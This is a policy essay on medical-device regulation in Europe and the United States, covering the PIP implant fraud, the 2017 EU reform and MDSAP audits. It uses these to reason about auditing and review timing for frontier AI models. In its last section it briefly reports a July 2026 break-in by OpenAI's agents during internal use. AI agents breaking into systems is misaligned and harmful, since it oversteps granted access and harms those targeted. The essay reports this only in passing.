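Europe approved the most novel devices far sooner than the United States. According to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, the typical American delay was 36.3 months for devices that needed a new premarket approval, but only one month for those with 510(k) clearance. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found gaps of three to seven years for a group of heart and blood-vessel devices.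 Only seven of the 27 devices they examined had American approval. Much of this delay was presumably time spent gathering evidence, because a trial has to recruit patients and follow them for months or years.

### Did the slower route prevent harm?

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new devices for the heart, joints and nervous system that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%).

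After adjusting for device type, approval route, company size and time, the researchers found that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices that Europe approved first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). For recalls alone, the rate was 4.6 times as high, according to Cardiac Rhythm News' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

The difference is large, but the two groups weren't alike. The FDA hadn't approved 103 of the 232 devices by the end of the study, perhaps because it had doubts about them or because the company never applied. Companies may also have taken their riskiest ideas to Europe first because approval was easier there. The adjustment can't fully account for such differences.

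The devices were also hard to find. The EU had no public register, so the researchers searched press releases and financial filings, as TechNewsLit (2016) explains, and could easily have missed products from small companies. Britain's regulator had told reporters that a list of the highest-risk devices "would not be helpful or beneficial", according to the BMJ investigation *Europeans are left to their own devices*. Alert records came only from the United States, Britain and Germany, so a device sold only in Italy could have hurt patients without appearing in the results. That would make the European route look safer than it was.

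Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. Some of the alerts concerned software updates, and faults in a rarely used device may never be discovered. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, a study of 28,556 American devices, found that those with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall risk of those with 510(k) clearance. This is probably because the FDA reserves the stricter review for high-risk devices and monitors many of them more closely afterwards.

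Even if the European route did cause more alerts, private certifiers may not be to blame. European law required less clinical evidence than American law, so an honest and careful notified body could have certified a valve that the FDA would have sent back for a trial. Hwang and colleagues compared two whole systems, so their study can't separate the effect of the legal standard from the effect of who applied it.

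The study also didn't count patients who benefited from getting a device three years earlier. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) weighed the benefits of testing against those of earlier access for coronary stents, small tubes that hold blocked arteries open. It combined European and American data with an economic model in which doctors learn from testing which products are good, but testing raises costs and delays sales. In the model, the United States required about the right amount of testing, and Europe would have gained from requiring more.

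Early access to a device may be worth less than it seems because doctors don't trust an untested device. Hwang told TCTMD that devices without trial results sell poorly in Europe and that sales pick up once the results appear. Those results often come from trials that the FDA required. European patients therefore got some of the benefit of the FDA's requirement without having to wait for the trials, and they would lose that benefit if the United States dropped the requirement too.

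### The breast implants nobody examined

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* describes the best-known failure of a notified body. Around 2000 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) began to fill some of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical gel. It chose the implants at random, kept large purchases of the silicone out of its business records and falsified invoices for the gel. By the time PIP implants came off the market in 2010, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received them, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

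PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company. It made eight assessments at PIP's factory between 1998 and 2008, and PIP knew about every visit in advance. TÜV never physically inspected an implant and never audited PIP's business records.

A longer review before the first sale would probably have made no difference, since the fraud seems to have started after TÜV's first assessment. Testing a few implants from the warehouse could have exposed it cheaply. If half the implants contained industrial silicone, for example, a laboratory that opened five at random would have had a 3% chance of finding none of the bad ones.

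An FDA inspector had visited PIP in 2000 and found serious faults in how it made another type of implant, filled with salt water. The FDA sent PIP a warning letter, but PIP kept selling in Europe for ten more years.

PIP went bankrupt, so many women sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000. A German court rejected her claim in 2013, partly because she hadn't shown that her implants contained the wrong silicone. The appeal court held that TÜV owed her no duty, because its job was to help the manufacturer put products on the market.

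The EU's highest court disagreed with that last point in February 2017, ruling that a notified body's work is partly meant to protect patients. But it also found that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. They had to act with due diligence, and to take action if they received evidence that a device might break the rules. Whether a patient could claim damages depended on national law.

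This gave notified bodies an incentive not to look closely. If they must investigate only when they have evidence of a problem, a body that looks at very little will seldom have to investigate. Unannounced visits and random tests avoid this because they don't depend on anyone suspecting fraud.

National courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found it liable even if PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. A French appeal court overturned that ruling in 2015, but a higher court reopened the case, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in 2020 it accepted in another case that patients could in principle sue a notified body that neglected its duties.

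The threat of such claims gives certifiers a reason to be careful, but it may also discourage competent companies from becoming certifiers. It also works slowly, since the first women to sue waited about a decade for a clear answer.

### Shopping for a lenient certifier

TÜV seems to have been deceived, so there is no need to assume that it was lenient to keep a customer. But the European system lets manufacturers look for a lenient notified body. If 48 of 50 notified bodies are strict, a company with a poor product needs to find only one of the other two.

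In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of an invented hip implant with dangerous design faults, and found certifiers who were prepared to approve it. So it was possible to find a lenient certifier, but confidentiality makes it very hard to find out how many companies tried. Most companies probably care more about speed, price and whether the assessor understands their product than about leniency. Certifiers also have reputations to protect, and a government can withdraw their designation.

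### The 2017 reform and its queue

The PIP scandal helped persuade the EU to replace its rules. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires more clinical evidence for high-risk devices and an unannounced visit to the manufacturer at least once every five years, with tests of sample products. Every notified body also had to reapply for designation and meet stricter requirements for its staff and procedures.

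Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in the early 2010s. Only 18 had a designation under the new regulation in 2020, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The number rose to 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. The regulation was meant in part to remove weak certifiers, so the fall was partly a success. But good certifiers also had to wait for designation, and then had to reassess devices that had been on sale for years.

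The number of notified bodies is a poor guide to how much work they can do. Of the 41 that answered Team-NB's survey, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates by the end of 2025, while half had issued 68 or fewer.

The EU postponed the start of the regulation by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. In 2023 it extended the deadline for many devices with old certificates, to the end of 2027 for most of the riskiest and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided the manufacturer had applied for a new certificate. Without this extension, hospitals could have lost devices because nobody had reassessed them in time. But it also kept devices on sale under rules the EU had decided were too weak.

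The queue is still long. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys notified bodies for the European Commission, counted 31,902 applications, about 18,000 certificates and 989 refusals by the end of February 2026. The exact backlog is unclear because one application can lead to several certificates, manufacturers withdraw some applications, and many applications only concern changes to certified devices. Chen's *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis* (2026) put the backlog at over 15,000 by subtracting certificates from applications in an earlier survey, a method that can give only a rough guess.

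Most notified bodies take 13 to 18 months to certify a company's quality system. When they also certify a product, 51% take 13 to 18 months and another 41% take longer. These times start when the two sides sign a contract, which usually happens within two months of the application.

Manufacturers cause a lot of this delay. In a 2025 survey, they accounted for 58% of the time on average and notified bodies for 42%, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 notified bodies said more than half of the applications they received were complete. By then, 48 of the 52 were taking new customers, so finding a certifier is no longer the main problem for most companies.

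New deadlines may therefore help less than companies hope. I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* says a 2026 regulation gives notified bodies at most 30 days for the contract, 120 for the audit, 90 for the product documents and 20 for the decision, for a total of 260 days. In a typical 16-month certification, the notified body accounts for 42% of the time, or about 200 days. If the limits count only the notified body's own time, many certifications that take well over a year would already meet them.

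### What the reform has cost and gained

More than half of the EU's device companies have cut their product range because the new rules on devices and diagnostic tests are so complex, according to an EY study for the Commission cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. The figure doesn't show whether patients lost anything important, since a company might have dropped an old product that few doctors wanted or a catheter for newborn babies that had no good substitute.

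Products with few buyers are most at risk of being withdrawn, because a certificate costs the same however few units are sold. Suppose certification costs €100,000 and lasts five years. A company that sells 100,000 catheters a year has to recover 20 cents on each, but one that sells 200 a year has to recover €100. The second company is much more likely to withdraw its catheter, even if it is just as safe.

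Nobody seems to have shown yet whether the reform has made European devices safer. The refusals are weak evidence either way, because the most common reasons were that the notified body wasn't qualified for the device or that the application was incomplete. Assessors may have made many devices safer by asking for changes, but the surveys don't count those changes. Researchers could compare alerts for similar devices with old and new certificates. They would have to do so before the old certificates disappear by the end of 2028, and allow for the fact that companies probably moved their best products first.

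### One audit for five regulators

Inspectors from different countries used to visit the same global companies separately and ask about much the same procedures. In 2012 an international forum of device regulators began work on a shared audit. This became the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), which began as a pilot in 2014 and became fully operational in 2017, according to *MDSAP Audit Preparation Guide* (Chen, 2026). Its five full members are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States.

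Suppose the Galway company sells its valve in Canada, Japan and the United States. It hires an auditing organisation that the members have recognised. The auditors check the company's quality system against ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers, and against extra requirements from each of the three countries. For example, they check how the company records complaints, controls design changes, selects suppliers and reports injuries. They return every year and repeat the full audit every third year.

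The auditors grade each fault from 1 to 5, and all three regulators can use the same report. If the auditors find a very serious fault or signs of fraud, they must warn the regulators within days. If PIP's regulators had shared audits this way, Europe would have been much more likely to act on what the FDA inspector found in 2000.

Each regulator decides what to do with the report. Canada requires an MDSAP audit for all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA accepts one in place of its routine inspections but can't use the audits for premarket purposes, according to McCarty (2025), in *Little interest shown in premarket use of MDSAP audits*. Japan may skip its own factory visit, as GMP Compliance's *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices* explains. A good audit doesn't oblige any of them to approve the valve, since a company can have excellent records and still make a valve that leaks.

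The EU is only an observer, though some of its certifiers already use the programme. At the end of 2025, 17 of the 53 notified bodies for devices and diagnostic tests were also MDSAP auditors or had a sister company that was. The Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 1,620 certificates under the 2017 regulation, about 9% of the total, came from combined audits. European officials are working on a single report for both systems, but this will take time, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026). Britain and South Korea have expressed interest in joining the council that runs the programme.

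The programme's growth suggests that regulators and companies find it useful, but it isn't evidence that patients benefit. No published comparison seems to show whether companies under the programme have fewer recalls than others. Manufacturers also still choose and pay their auditors, which creates a risk of leniency. The members reduce that risk by assessing the auditing organisations together and reading their reports, so five regulators have a chance to notice a careless auditor.

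### A single audit of a frontier developer

Frontier AI developers could have a similar audit. It would examine the company and leave decisions about its models to each government.

| Subject | What one auditor could check for every country | What each country would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Who can copy a model's weights, and how the company detects intruders | How much protection is enough |
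| Testing | Whether staff ran the tests they promised and recorded failures | Which tests it wants, and which results rule out release |
| Changes | Whether the company retests a model after further training | Whether the new version needs a new review |
| Incidents | Whether the company finds and reports them on time | The deadlines and the penalties |
| Content | Whether filters work as the company describes | What a model may say |

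Differences between national laws needn't prevent this, since an AI auditor could add each country's requirements to a common list, as MDSAP auditors do.

The audit would also add almost no delay to approval, because it would happen on a regular schedule rather than when a model is ready for release. If auditors visited in March and the developer finished a model in June, regulators in Canberra and Tokyo would already know how well the company keeps records and protects its weights. They could spend the time before release reviewing the model itself. But the audit would save little time in a country whose review is mainly testing for dangerous abilities, because those tests would still be needed.

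Auditors would need to look beyond the documents, which TÜV did not do. They could arrive unannounced and use a cryptographic fingerprint to check that the weights running on the company's servers are the ones the laboratory tested. They could also compare the data centre's electricity and computing records with the training runs the developer has declared. A developer might try to hide a training run, as PIP hid its purchases of silicone, but it would have to falsify several sets of records that different people keep.

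The choice of auditor would matter even more for frontier AI than it does for devices. Europe's notified bodies have over 13,000 device clients, an average of about 260 each, so most can afford to lose one. There are only a few frontier developers, and an auditor that specialised in them might depend on one or two for most of its income. Governments could avoid this by collecting a fee from every developer, assigning the auditors themselves and changing them every few years.

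## How long a review is worth: a worked calculation

An audit on a fixed schedule needn't hold up a release, but testing a newly finished model usually does. The wait is worthwhile if the review prevents more harm, on average, than people lose by waiting. As a formula, a review pays when

p × q × L > B × d + C

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, q is the chance that the review finds the fault and the developer fixes it, and L is the loss that the fix avoids. B is the benefit people forgo each day of the delay, d is the delay in days, and C is the cost of the review.

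Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of new models have a serious fault, a review leads to a fix half the time, and an unfixed fault does $5 billion of harm. Each day of waiting costs the public $1 million, the review takes 30 days, and C is small enough to ignore. The review then prevents $50 million of harm on average (0.02 × 0.5 × $5 billion) and costs $30 million (30 × $1 million).

Most such reviews prevent no harm. Of 100 models, 98 have no serious fault, one has a fault that the reviewers miss, and one has a fault that is found and fixed. The 100 delays cost $3 billion, and the fix prevents $5 billion of harm. The first 50 reviews might not include that fix, so anyone who looked only at them could easily conclude that the system was a waste of time.

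### Adding a second review

The first review cuts the chance of a remaining fault to 1%, so an equally good and fully independent second review saves another $25 million. That isn't worth a second month of waiting, which costs $30 million. But if both reviewers work during the same month, the second adds no delay and is worthwhile as long as its staff and computing cost less than $25 million.

If the second reviewer shares the first one's blind spots and finds a tenth of the missed faults, the second review saves only $5 million.

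| Arrangement | Harm avoided ($ million) | Cost of delay ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Two independent reviews, one after the other | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Two independent reviews at the same time | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| Two similar reviews, one after the other | 55 | 60 | −5 |
| Two similar reviews at the same time | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| One review, then a five-day check of its report that finds a tenth of the missed faults | 55 | 35 | 20 |

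On these figures, a country that would only repeat the first country's tests should accept its results. A country with different tests should run them at the same time, as medicines regulators do when they review a cancer drug together. The worst choice is to wait for the first country to finish and then repeat its tests. With four independent reviews in a row, the public would lose $120 million by waiting and avoid about $94 million of harm.

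In the table, every review holds up the release everywhere. If a model is already on sale in the first country, a second country's review delays only its own market. If the second country has a tenth of the users, its 30-day wait costs $3 million. If the harm stays local, as with bad medical advice in the local language, the review saves a tenth of $25 million, or $2.5 million, so it still isn't quite worthwhile.

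Cyber-attackers can use a model released in the first country against targets anywhere, so keeping it out of the second country protects almost nobody. But if the second review finds a fault and the developer fixes it worldwide, the world gains up to $25 million from a wait that cost one small country $3 million. That country gets only about a tenth of the gain, so it has little reason to do the review unless others help pay for it. The worldwide benefit is a better argument for repeating some reviews than the one governments usually give, that they need to protect their own citizens.

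### How much the inputs matter

The first review breaks even when p is 1.2%. Nobody knows whether the figure for frontier models is 1% or 3%, and it surely varies between models. The benefit, B, is also uncertain. If 200 million people each gain one cent a day by using the new model instead of the old one, B is $2 million, and the 30-day review costs more than it saves.

Rare disasters make the calculation even less certain. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $5 trillion loss would make the same review worth $250 million, five times its value in the main example. No record of past releases could show whether the chance was one in 10,000 or one in a million. People who disagree about how long to test frontier models often disagree about this probability, and better accounting of delays won't resolve that disagreement.

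Regulators can measure other inputs by recording d and estimating q, the latter by giving testers models with planted faults. They also need to know how quickly the benefit of further testing declines. Suppose testers find half of the remaining faults every 30 days. The first day of testing then saves about $2.3 million, the thirtieth about $1.2 million and the sixtieth about $0.6 million. The best time to stop is after about 36 days, when another day would save less than the $1 million it costs.

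Ending the review a week early or late makes very little difference in this example, but a queue matters more. If the model waits 20 days before anyone starts a 30-day review, the delay costs $50 million and the entire gain disappears.

### When the regulator keeps asking for more

The formula assumes a fixed set of products, but a demanding regulator can lead companies to abandon good ones, as may have happened with American drugs after 1962. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study this with a model of a company and a regulator. The company pays for research and profits from approval whether the product is good or bad. The regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one, but doesn't pay for the research. Both see every result and use it to update their estimate of the chance that the product is good. If the estimate falls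 too far, the company abandons the product.

Suppose approving a bad product does four times as much harm as approving a good one does good. Approval is then worthwhile, on average, once the chance that the product is good passes 80%. If the company can apply only once and the regulator must answer yes or no, the company stops its research at exactly 80%. If the regulator can instead keep asking for more evidence, it requires a higher figure, say 95%, because the company pays for the extra research. Some companies with good products then abandon their research too early.

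The regulator can do better by committing to a standard in between, say 90% (again an invented figure), before the research begins. In the model, both sides are at least as well off with such a commitment as with open-ended demands. If research cost nothing and nobody minded waiting, the commitment would also give the best possible result for society. When research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that society does better if the company decides when to apply and the regulator has to give a final answer. More bad products get through, but companies abandon fewer good ones.

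That last result counts the company's profits as part of society's gain. It also depends on everyone seeing the research, but a frontier developer can keep a worrying test result to itself. The paper therefore supports publishing approval criteria in advance, which the White House has not done, more strongly than it supports leaving the timing to developers.

### Waiting to see whether a technology is dangerous

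Waiting can help show how dangerous a technology is, even if nobody tests it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy whose industries can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some industries that have switched can't go back. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, so society should let the least dangerous industries switch first.

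An industry should switch when its extra output today exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries that have switched can't go back. At the start, each industry that switches therefore has a 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5% chance per year of getting stuck and suffering damage of one to five times its output.

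On these assumptions, every industry should use the new technology only after about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement slows adoption because, in this economic model, a more capable technology also does more damage, and when future gains are growing fast, a short delay sacrifices little compared with an irreversible disaster. If the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

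These results don't justify a 30-day pause before each release. With the same figures, a month without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one from 20% to about 19.93%, and lowering it to 10% would take about 16 years without one. A month's pause is useful only if somebody uses it to test the model or prepare for its release.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. They acknowledge that early use could teach people more, or raise the risk, and that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the figures. Most practically, they find that a government can improve on unregulated adoption by letting low-risk industries choose freely and making high-risk ones wait until a set date. For frontier AI, a government could allow a model to be used for drafting letters immediately but keep it out of power stations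 until people have more experience with it. This works only if the government can control how people use the model.

### Faults that appear only in use

Some faults will never show up in a laboratory, perhaps because they depend on what millions of people do with a model. For these faults, q is zero, so a longer review delays the release without finding them. A developer can instead release the model to a small group first and watch what happens.

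Suppose the developer in the main example gives the model to a tenth of its customers for 30 days. Half of the serious faults show up in that time, and each of those faults does $500 million of harm instead of $5 billion because only a tenth of the customers have the model. The staged release saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $4.5 billion, or $45 million on average. The other customers go without the model for a month, which loses nine-tenths of that month's total benefit, or $27 million. If the developer starts with the customers who gain most, and they account for 40% of the benefit, the loss falls to $18 million.

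*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) provides some theoretical support for this approach. In its model, people learn about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting, and nobody can reverse an expansion. The company may know more than the regulator and may ignore part of the harm to others. The regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows, by capping how widely the company can deploy the technology in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives.

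The company is always free to expand more slowly than the cap allows. If it does, it has probably learned something worrying, and its caution helps the public too. This assumes that a bad outcome also hurts the company, even if it hurts everyone else more. A start-up that will go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds may not meet that condition. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reaches a similar result for risky research, with a fixed fee and a hard limit on experiments.

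Staged release also fails if a single early customer can do all the damage. One terrorist among the first thousand users could cause the same epidemic as one among a billion. The developer therefore has to vet the first customers when the concern is the model's dangerous abilities. For finding ordinary faults, a random tenth of customers may be better because it resembles the public more closely.

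Learning after release is most useful if someone can act on it. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares approval before release, withdrawal after it, and liability for harm. For products that greatly benefit people other than the maker, such as a vaccine in a pandemic, it recommends lenient approval and shielding the maker from liability so that it keeps testing. For products with few such benefits, it recommends using liability to discourage excessive experiments. But in its model, the regulator can always take a bad product off the market. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines activities that are costly to undo, and finds that a regulator should sometimes promise never to reopen its decision.

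### Open weights

Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, so L is larger. Suppose a fault in a hosted model does $50 million of harm a day and the developer fixes it after 100 days. The loss is $5 billion, as before. If the weights are public and people keep using the faulty version for 1,000 days, the loss is $50 billion. The same 30-day review is then worth $500 million. Even the second review, which shares the first one's blind spots, saves $50 million, enough to justify another month.

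This comparison overstates the difference if attackers could soon get a similar model elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines who has to wait when a developer keeps its weights private. A foreign intelligence service may steal the weights or use a rival's model, while volunteers who maintain free software may have no alternative. In that case, the delay holds back the volunteers more than the intelligence service. But it also holds back amateur criminals, who may be numerous enough to justify it.

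Commey compares four policies: keeping control of the model, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost no safeguards. Each is best under some assumptions. Keeping control was best in 8% of the cases he tried with a narrow range of assumptions and in 32% with a wide range. These percentages depend on the cases he chose, so they aren't probabilities, but they show how little anyone can conclude without measuring how fast attackers find substitutes.

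### Giving defenders a head start

The calculation so far leaves out the head start that a review like the American one gives defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. The paper treats the timing of a release as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, write and test a patch, send it out and wait for people to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and exploit it, and can also learn how by studying the patch.

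If the attacker and defender get a better model on the same day, the defender gains nothing and may end up worse off. If the defender gets it first, the defender has time to finish its longer job. Landolt and colleagues find that this early access is best for both the defender and the developer across the range of abilities they tested. However, their estimates of those abilities came from a panel of language models, and they assume that the attacker has only the previous generation until the public release.

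Commey drops that last assumption and calculates the chance that a defender installs its protection before the attacker finds a substitute and before the public release:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In this formula, μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative rates, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers about a year (λ = 0.95). A 30-day head start succeeds only about 18% of the time, and a one-year head start about 70%. If defenders averaged one month instead of five, the 30-day figure would rise to about 60%. Governments might therefore get more from helping hospitals and water companies install patches faster than from asking developers to wait longer.

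### Rivals and use inside the company

An unreviewed rival reduces both sides of the formula. Suppose a similar model is already on sale and four-fifths of the harm would happen through it anyway. The review now saves only $10 million. But customers can use the rival during the wait, so the public may lose only $200,000 a day, or $6 million in a month. A month-long review is still worthwhile for the public, though the developer may lose far more than $6 million in sales. If the rival's model is less safe, every customer who switches adds to the harm, and reviewing only one of the two models could leave the public worse off.

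Delaying public release also does not prevent harm from the developer's own use of the model, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. If a fifth of the $5 billion in expected harm comes from use inside the company, a review before public release can avoid at most $4 billion, and its value falls from $50 million to $40 million.

The developer also keeps some of the benefit while everyone else waits, especially if the model helps build its successor. A long delay before public release could then widen the gap between what the developer can do and what its customers and critics can do. Limits on internal use, like those reported in the White House framework, would narrow that gap but raise B by slowing research. Reviewers could avoid some of this loss by starting during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes.
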